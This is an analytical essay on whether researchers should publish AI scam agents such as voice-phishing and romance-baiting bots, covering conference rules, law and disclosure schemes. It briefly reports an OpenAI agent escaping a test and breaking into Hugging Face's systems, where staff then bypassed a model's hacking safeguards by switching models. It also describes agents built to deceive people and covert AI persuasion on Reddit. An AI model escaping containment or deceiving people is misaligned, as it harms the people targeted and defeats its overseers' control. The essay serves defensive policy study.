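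Claims also need to be checked, which is harder when researchers withhold details. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) leaves out its targets and attack instructions, presents anonymised results, and acknowledges that outsiders are therefore less able to repeat the experiments.

For scam agents, data have so far been more useful than code for finding errors, such as the inconsistent percentages for ScamAgent. Code becomes necessary when two teams get different results from what should be the same agent. Researchers can share the code privately, though a gatekeeper may turn away defenders. Happe and colleagues describe how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an OpenAI agent that had escaped a test. Safeguards against hacking blocked the staff's preferred model from helping, so they switched to an open-weight one.

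Both sides can cite the ViKing experiment's results on warnings. Stronger warnings more than halved the share of people who disclosed sensitive information, and Figueiredo and colleagues calculate that this made each successful call up to 2.32 times as expensive for the attacker. Supporters of publication can argue that warnings work and that the experiment showed which ones work best, while supporters of restraint can point out that the warnings contained nothing about how ViKing worked. A third of the people who received the strongest warning still disclosed the information, which also fits the view that no defence can fully prevent the exploitation of human trust.

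These conclusions are compatible because researchers had to build an agent to learn which warnings reduce the harm, but the public can benefit from what they learned without seeing the agent.

### Do attack papers lead to defences?

The case for publishing attacks assumes that defenders will use them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) tested part of this assumption on 54 papers about AI agents that break into computer systems. In 31 papers (57%), the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse the work. Only eight papers (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricted access to the code or advice to defenders specifically about AI attackers. Nearly all 54 papers (91%) described how the team had kept its own experiment safe.

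The teams released code for 21 of the 54 agents and printed attack prompts for another six. In four cases they withheld or restricted code, citing security. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 41% included some advice or countermeasure, compared with 26% of the others, but with 27 papers in each group the difference could easily be chance.

Happe and Cito counted what the papers contained, so their audit cannot show what defenders did after reading them. But it weakens the general argument that publishing such work helps defenders. Only eight of the 54 papers on hacking agents gave preparing defenders as a benefit of the work, while 39 mentioned a shortage of security testers or wider access to testing. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) reports a similar pattern in research on the security of language technology, where most papers do not mention misuse and none discusses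 dual use.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences in the bibliographies of 16 review papers on AI security. The four leading security conferences had between about 2 and 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang attributes this imbalance to the way academics reward each other. An attack paper only has to show one system failing under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks without making the system slower or less useful.

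These papers are about attacks on AI systems, not fraud committed with them, and the bibliographies reflect what reviewers chose to cite. Zhang also acknowledges that some defences exist only inside companies, and that a young field may need many attack papers because nobody can defend against a threat they do not understand. But once researchers understand a threat well, another attack paper may be worth less than a better defence.

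By that standard, the first demonstrations of AI callers in 2024 were more useful than another one would be now. The week-long chat experiment was still informative in 2026 because it measured something new, the growth of trust. Another demonstration of an agent obtaining invented passwords by phone would add little unless it tested a safeguard, such as a call-back rule or a bank's payment delay.

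### Did ViKing influence CallFlow?

If criminals had copied a published agent, that would be direct evidence of harm. The timing makes it possible that CallFlow, the AI caller in the Mexican fraud kit Balonx, is a copy of ViKing. Figueiredo and colleagues posted their first paper on ViKing in September 2024. Group-IB traces Balonx's development to June 2025 and its commercial launch to October 2025. ViKing and CallFlow both connect a phone line to speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. They use the same suppliers for the language model and the main synthetic voice, but their speech recognition and phone connections differ.

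However, the order of events does not show that the gang copied ViKing. The June date comes from a code repository that Group-IB links to the kit as a whole, and the company does not say when work on CallFlow began. The gang also had a motive long before ViKing existed, since the earliest web address that Group-IB connects to these campaigns dates from 2019. It already used fake bank pages and recruited among telephone fraudsters, so it did not need a research paper to see the use of an automated caller.

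The shared design is also hardly evidence that CallFlow copied the ViKing paper, because most developers would probably choose it whether or not they had read the paper. The original ChatGPT Voice, which was available before the paper, used the same chain. The shared suppliers are only slightly stronger evidence, because both were prominent sellers of such services.

Several kinds of evidence could show a real connection:

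- unusual wording, choices or mistakes from the ViKing paper in CallFlow's instructions or code
- a link to the paper in the developers' notes or messages
- a version history in which parts of CallFlow appear soon after the matching part of the paper became public
- testimony from a developer

Group-IB had access to leaked repositories and may be able to check some of this. It names no research source in its account, but it also does not describe looking for one.

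A paper could also influence a criminal tool without leaving a trace in its code. A developer might have seen a headline about ViKing, concluded that automated calls worked and built CallFlow without opening the paper. The finding alone would have helped a criminal, and withholding ViKing's code would not have prevented it. Researchers would have to compare the growth of criminal AI callers before and after a publication with the growth of similar tools that no paper had described to detect such influence. Even then, falling prices and better models could explain much of the change.

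The same dates give little support to the claim that criminals were ahead of researchers. The known evidence of criminal AI callers is more recent than ViKing, but earlier callers may have existed, since criminals have good reason to hide their tools.

### Old models and new coding tools

Models change faster than researchers can publish, so a reader may mistake the success rates of old models, such as the three that Badhe tested, for those of current ones.

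This objection applies to the measurements more than to the design. Happe and colleagues point out that anyone can later replace the model inside an agent. Cochise, a hacking agent that two of them built, became 16 to 25 times as successful with a newer generation of models. Results like this undermine the reassurance, which researchers often give, that their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use. Only two of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited acknowledged that better models would make the agent more open to abuse.

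In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to judge a whole line of research by what it might lead to, not by the weaknesses of one model. Some critics had dismissed fears about GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models had already begun to solve that problem. Similarly, newer models may make a scam agent's released code more dangerous and its published success rates less useful. Defenders would therefore gain more from a test repeated on each new model, as Squire's marketplace scam could be, than from a single set of figures.

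Researchers achieve less by withholding their code if coding tools can build a scam agent from a description. Happe and colleagues report that people without training already use language models to write hacking tools, and expect this to favour attackers in the short term. If coding tools cut the work of building an AI caller from 260 hours to 26, withholding the code delays a criminal by days instead of weeks.

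How a coding tool changes the risk of publishing a design depends on whether criminals need the paper to tell the tool what to build. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 would-be fraudsters could build an agent without help, 150 could build one with a design, and 400 could run finished code. Suppose a coding tool lets 350 of them build an agent from a description. If they can all write that description themselves, publishing the design adds no new operators and publishing the code adds only 50. If all but the original 50 need the paper to write it, publishing the design adds 300 operators, compared with 100 without the tool.

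A criminal could probably build a phone scam agent without the paper, because the parts are so familiar. An agent that carries on a romance scam for several months is harder to describe, so a detailed account of its memory and timing may now be nearly as sensitive as its code. Researchers therefore still have reason to withhold details, but coding tools make it less useful to withhold only the code.

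The same tools also reduce what defenders lose when researchers keep code private. A bank's security team can use them to build its own test agent, and it doesn't need to hide what it is doing.

### Why people with the same facts disagree

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) trace much of the disagreement over openness to different beliefs about the risks, whether restraint works, and what the future will require. Some people value openness so highly that they would oppose restrictions whatever the consequences, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most people's positions depend on these more specific beliefs.

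Secrecy also has risks. If only a few wealthy laboratories see how scam agents work, they gain power over everybody else, and outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories' safeguards are adequate. People who accept the same results for ViKing can still disagree about publication, depending on whether they fear unskilled fraudsters or unaccountable companies more.

Beliefs about whether withholding an agent delays criminals are easier to test. People who expect criminals to build the same agent within weeks will see little point in withholding it, while those who expect a year's delay will see time for banks to introduce defences. Evidence from seized servers, criminal price lists and trials of coding tools could narrow this disagreement. The tools and criminal products of 2026 have already made a long delay less likely for phone agents.

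The third kind of belief has changed most since 2019. Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote that the sooner much more capable systems were coming, the more worthwhile it would be to develop careful publication habits early. Those systems have arrived, so the remaining dispute is about which habits to adopt.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also separate three choices that people tend to treat as one: what to release, when, and to whom. Researchers could release measurements to everyone now, share prompts with model developers before publication, and give code only to teams that need to repeat the experiment. People who want public evidence and people who fear giving fraudsters instructions could both accept this arrangement, though they would still disagree about who should decide which teams qualify.

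## Which rules govern publication?

No single authority decides whether researchers may publish a scam agent. Ethics boards, model developers, conferences and courts can each object, but at different times and to different parts of the work.

| Who can object | When | What they can stop | What they usually leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Before the study | An experiment on people | Later misuse of the results |
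| Model developer | At any time | Use of its own models | The paper |
| Conference or journal | After submission | Publication in its own pages | Copies posted elsewhere |
| Court | Usually after publication | Distribution that breaks a law | Legal but risky details |

Researchers can make a paper public even if a conference refuses it, by posting a preprint, a version that has not gone through peer review. USENIX, which runs a leading computer security conference, and NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, both allow this while reviewers are still reading the paper.

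### Early attempts to set rules

In 2018 Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI. They suggested that researchers in areas of special concern could assess the risks before publishing and use the result to decide how much to release.

AI research in general still has no such system. The nearest successor came in 2020, when NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact. A year later NeurIPS moved these questions into a checklist, and under its current handbook authors don't need a separate section on the subject. Authors therefore assess their own work, usually once it is finished, and an outsider looks at the risk only if a reviewer raises a concern.

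OpenAI tried a different method, called staged release, with GPT-2, the language model it had partly held back. It published weaker versions first and watched for misuse before publishing stronger ones. It released the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API, which let it cut off abusive users.

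A scam agent has no smaller version to release first. Researchers could publish the finding, then the design, then the code, but they would struggle to detect misuse between stages because criminals who copy a published design have no reason to reveal that they did.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and charities, published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose possible harms, their managers to review projects earlier, and conferences to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. Several conferences now have a separate ethics review. Earlier review has been harder to establish because the ethics board is the main body that sees a project before it starts.

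### Why ethics boards seldom judge misuse

American universities' ethics boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule. According to Stanford University's account of its own review system, the regulation says boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within their responsibility. The restriction presumably helps stop boards from blocking research because they dislike its political consequences, but it also applies to the risk that a criminal will copy a scam agent from a paper.

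According to Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB*, the United States is the only country that prohibits ethics boards from considering such consequences. Boards elsewhere can consider them, and the one that oversaw the voice-phishing system ViKing guided the publication of its results. But a board's usual task is to protect study participants, and its members may know little about fraud or language models.

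Some demonstrations may never reach a review board, because an experiment without outside participants generally needs no approval, even if the researchers plan to publish working code. Badhe tested ScamAgent on scripted programs, and Fang and colleagues played the victims themselves. A team that asks volunteers to chat with an agent for a week has to justify each deception, however little it plans to publish.

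Stanford set up an additional review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for certain university grants must describe their project's risks to society, and how they will reduce them, before they receive the money. When the National Science Foundation asked for advice on research ethics, the university's AI institute recommended drawing on this experience (Stanford HAI, 2024). A team building a scam agent could use such a review to decide in advance which records it will publish and whom it will warn, although nobody knows at that stage how well the agent will work.

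Conferences do not treat an ethics board's approval as sufficient. In its guidelines for 2026, USENIX told authors that ethics boards are not expected to understand computer security research well. It also told authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, likewise tells authors that they still need to discuss the effects on society even if a board has approved the research.

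### What conferences require

The table summarises the current rules of four venues that publish research on language models or fraud.

| Venue | Ethics statement | Code and data | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Public, unless the authors justify an exception | By the chairs and the reviewing committee |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required, separate section optional | Code encouraged, enough information to repeat the work expected | By the program chairs, in extreme cases |
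| ICLR 2027 | Recommended for papers that raise ethical questions | Encouraged | By the conference, at any point |
| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist required, separate section optional | Authors explain the terms of use of what they release | By reviewers and chairs |

The NeurIPS code of ethics comes closest to mentioning scam agents. Under the code, authors should state whether their approach could help somebody deceive people in ways that cause theft or fraud. Another passage prohibits circulating any work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". This probably doesn't exclude every scam agent, though read literally it could, because the passage is about human rights and the code elsewhere covers how authors should discuss fraud. Reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee, whose members comment on it but cannot reject it. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication later if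 it finds a violation.

ACL's process depends more on individual reviewers. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that reviewers often request an ethics review without giving a reason. They also say that a dataset on a sensitive subject such as misinformation does not need a full review just because it might have a dual use. A reviewer worried about a scam agent would therefore have to name a specific danger, such as a printed prompt that anyone could reuse.

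Withholding material can remedy an ethical problem with a paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* give the example of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation. The sample review concludes that the best the researchers can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. The same remedy would suit a scam-agent paper with useful findings but dangerous code.

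Journals can follow similar rules. TMLR, a machine learning journal, uses ethics comments mainly to help authors improve their papers and rarely rejects a paper for violating ethical principles.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix that identified everyone the research might affect and justified doing the research and publishing it as separate decisions. This year it made the appendix optional for 2027, although reviewers still judge the ethics of each paper. USENIX expects well-established methods to need little discussion and wants to concentrate on new or serious risks. In interviews, some security researchers have warned that too many rules encourage empty compliance, including ethics sections written by language models. But teams that have not thought about misuse may also be the ones that leave out an optional appendix.

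### When openness and caution collide

The code and prompts that let other researchers check a scam agent are also the most useful to a fraudster. NeurIPS asks authors to release risky models with safeguards and to provide enough information to reproduce their results, but its code of ethics has no rule for which takes priority when authors can't do both. NeurIPS gives special hardware and software that isn't free as examples of acceptable reasons for submitting code that others cannot run. Danger is not one of these examples, but the list is open-ended.

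USENIX explicitly allows authors to withhold some materials from publication. Under its 2027 rules, authors must list their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials that reviewers need to evaluate the paper. They should submit these if at all possible, including any they want to keep private, and state which ones they will not publish. Acceptable reasons for withholding an artifact include licences, harm to the people studied and "adversarial risk", which would cover use by criminals. The reviewers assigned to the paper see the material in confidence. If they accept the paper, a separate committee checks that everything the authors can publish is available.

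This procedure partly resolves the conflict, because a few experts can examine a scam agent that the public never sees. The 2026 rules were less suitable. Under one sentence, a paper could be accepted only if any artifacts provided at submission remained publicly available. Taken literally, this gave authors a reason to hide a dangerous program from reviewers too. The 2026 exemption also concerned attack methods that people might misuse "before defenses are deployed", which suits a software flaw better than a scam that exploits trust. The 2027 wording has no such time limit.

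USENIX does not define how large the risk must be, so the outcome depends on the authors' argument and the reviewers' judgement. The exemption does work in practice, since Gressel and colleagues published their romance-baiting study at the 2026 conference while withholding their agent's code and prompts. But authors could easily misread the rules. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a shorter summary for authors, describes sharing as mandatory and noncompliance as grounds for immediate rejection, without mentioning the exceptions.

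At ICLR, another large AI conference, researchers have to decide what to withhold before they submit. ICLR makes all submissions, including rejected ones, public after its decisions, and authors cannot delete a paper after the submission deadline. If reviewers rejected a paper because it contained a complete scam script, the script would still appear online. Code that authors upload with a paper also becomes public, but they can avoid this by sending reviewers a private link during the discussion period. In its code of ethics, last reviewed in August 2020, ICLR reserves the right to refuse work at any point, but its author guidelines describe no way to keep a dangerous submission private.

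### Terms of use and the law

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the use of their models for fraud. Researchers who build a scam agent may break these terms even if every victim is a program, and the company could close their account. Losing the account would end the experiments but not prevent publication, and this penalty would not affect a team using a downloaded model. USENIX's 2026 guidelines accept that researchers sometimes break a company's terms, provided they have considered the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate. Authors may leave the details out of the paper.

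ICML, a machine learning conference, makes authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies. The Act has banned certain AI systems since February 2025, including those that manipulate people deceptively and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It exempts systems that researchers develop and use only for science, so an agent used only in laboratory research should normally be legal. A public download that anyone can use for any purpose is harder to justify under that exemption.

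In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. A researcher could reply that the program was designed to study fraud, and there is no known prosecution for publishing a scam agent. But the offence gives researchers another reason to distinguish a written description from a program that can make scam calls.

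Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who test computers for flaws, but offers little to those who test whether a voice can deceive a person. It also does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

### Where to report a dangerous capability

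In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX told researchers to report software flaws to those responsible as soon as they found them, unless they had strong reasons to wait. For widespread problems, it recommended using a coordinating organisation such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

A proposal from June 2024 would extend coordinated disclosure to the capabilities of AI models. Developers and outside researchers would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a clearing house in the US government. The clearing house would identify the important reports and pass them to the agencies and companies able to respond, ideally well before the public found out. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. If a university team reported a scam agent, the clearing house could reach the many banks and phone companies that the team cannot contact on its own.

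The proposal only partly covered fraud. It took its definition from a 2023 executive order, which covered capabilities that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples were weapons of mass destruction, hacking and evading human control. The proposal suggested adding deception and persuasion, and it listed automated fraud among the harms that AI was already causing. An agent that can get a password from an office worker might still not pose a serious enough risk to qualify. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the reporting duty that the plan would have built on.

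Later proposals focus on AI companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, a centre that passes reports to every affected developer, and legal protection for people who report in good faith. It counts any behaviour that breaks a safety policy as a flaw, which would include a model agreeing to run a scam. In January 2026 HackerOne, which manages rewards for people who find flaws, published a standard promise that AI developers can adopt not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their own AI systems.

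Companies have defined their reward programmes more narrowly. OpenAI's original programme, from 2023, excluded cases where a user gets a model to produce harmful text. Anthropic's programmes of 2024 and 2025 paid for general methods of defeating its safeguards, mainly those against weapons of mass destruction. Both companies also accept reports of harmful behaviour without paying for them, and Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to both.

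A model developer can do little about some findings, such as the discovery that people trust an attentive listener. Banks and messaging companies would find such reports more useful, but neither proposals about model flaws nor companies' reward programmes are designed to reach them.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The experiment became public in 2025. According to The Decoder, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months without the users' knowledge. For some comments, a second model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, but nobody asked the users for consent.

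The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in advance. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment, the university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Its chief legal officer, quoted in Live Science, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and a breach of Reddit's user agreement.

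The researchers then decided not to publish their results. The committee had not required them to withhold the results, because it considered the findings important. The moderators had opposed publication, fearing that it would encourage similar experiments. An extended abstract was already circulating, so the decision did little to keep the findings secret.

The objection in the Zurich case was to how the researchers obtained their results, and it would apply even if the results were useless to criminals. For scam demonstrations, the case mainly affects the choice of participants. ViKing's volunteers had agreed in advance to studies that involve deception, and the university that received thousands of test phishing emails had helped to plan them. A team that let an agent phone strangers would have neither prior consent nor an institution's cooperation, and might be unable to publish even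 with an ethics board's approval. The case is a poor precedent for withholding a dangerous method, because the Zurich results were withheld for a different reason.

### The cryptography announcement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies now plan to switch to them earlier than before, in the first half of 2027.

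Anthropic had made a different choice in July and published its methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks in detail, one on a new digital signature scheme and one on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the methods the company withheld concerned weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

By that standard, researchers should withhold a scam agent's prompts and code, because everyone relies on the trust that the agent exploits. They could still announce that the agent works, as the companies did. But secrecy about weak cryptography is useful for a limited time, while users switch to a replacement, and people cannot switch to a safer form of trust. A team that withholds a romance-baiting agent therefore cannot name a date when release will be harmless. It needs another test for when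 to publish, such as whether criminals already sell an equivalent.

The discovery was kept secret, but outsiders could still check it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A university team has no such agency to examine its scam agent, but it can show the code to USENIX's reviewers in confidence.
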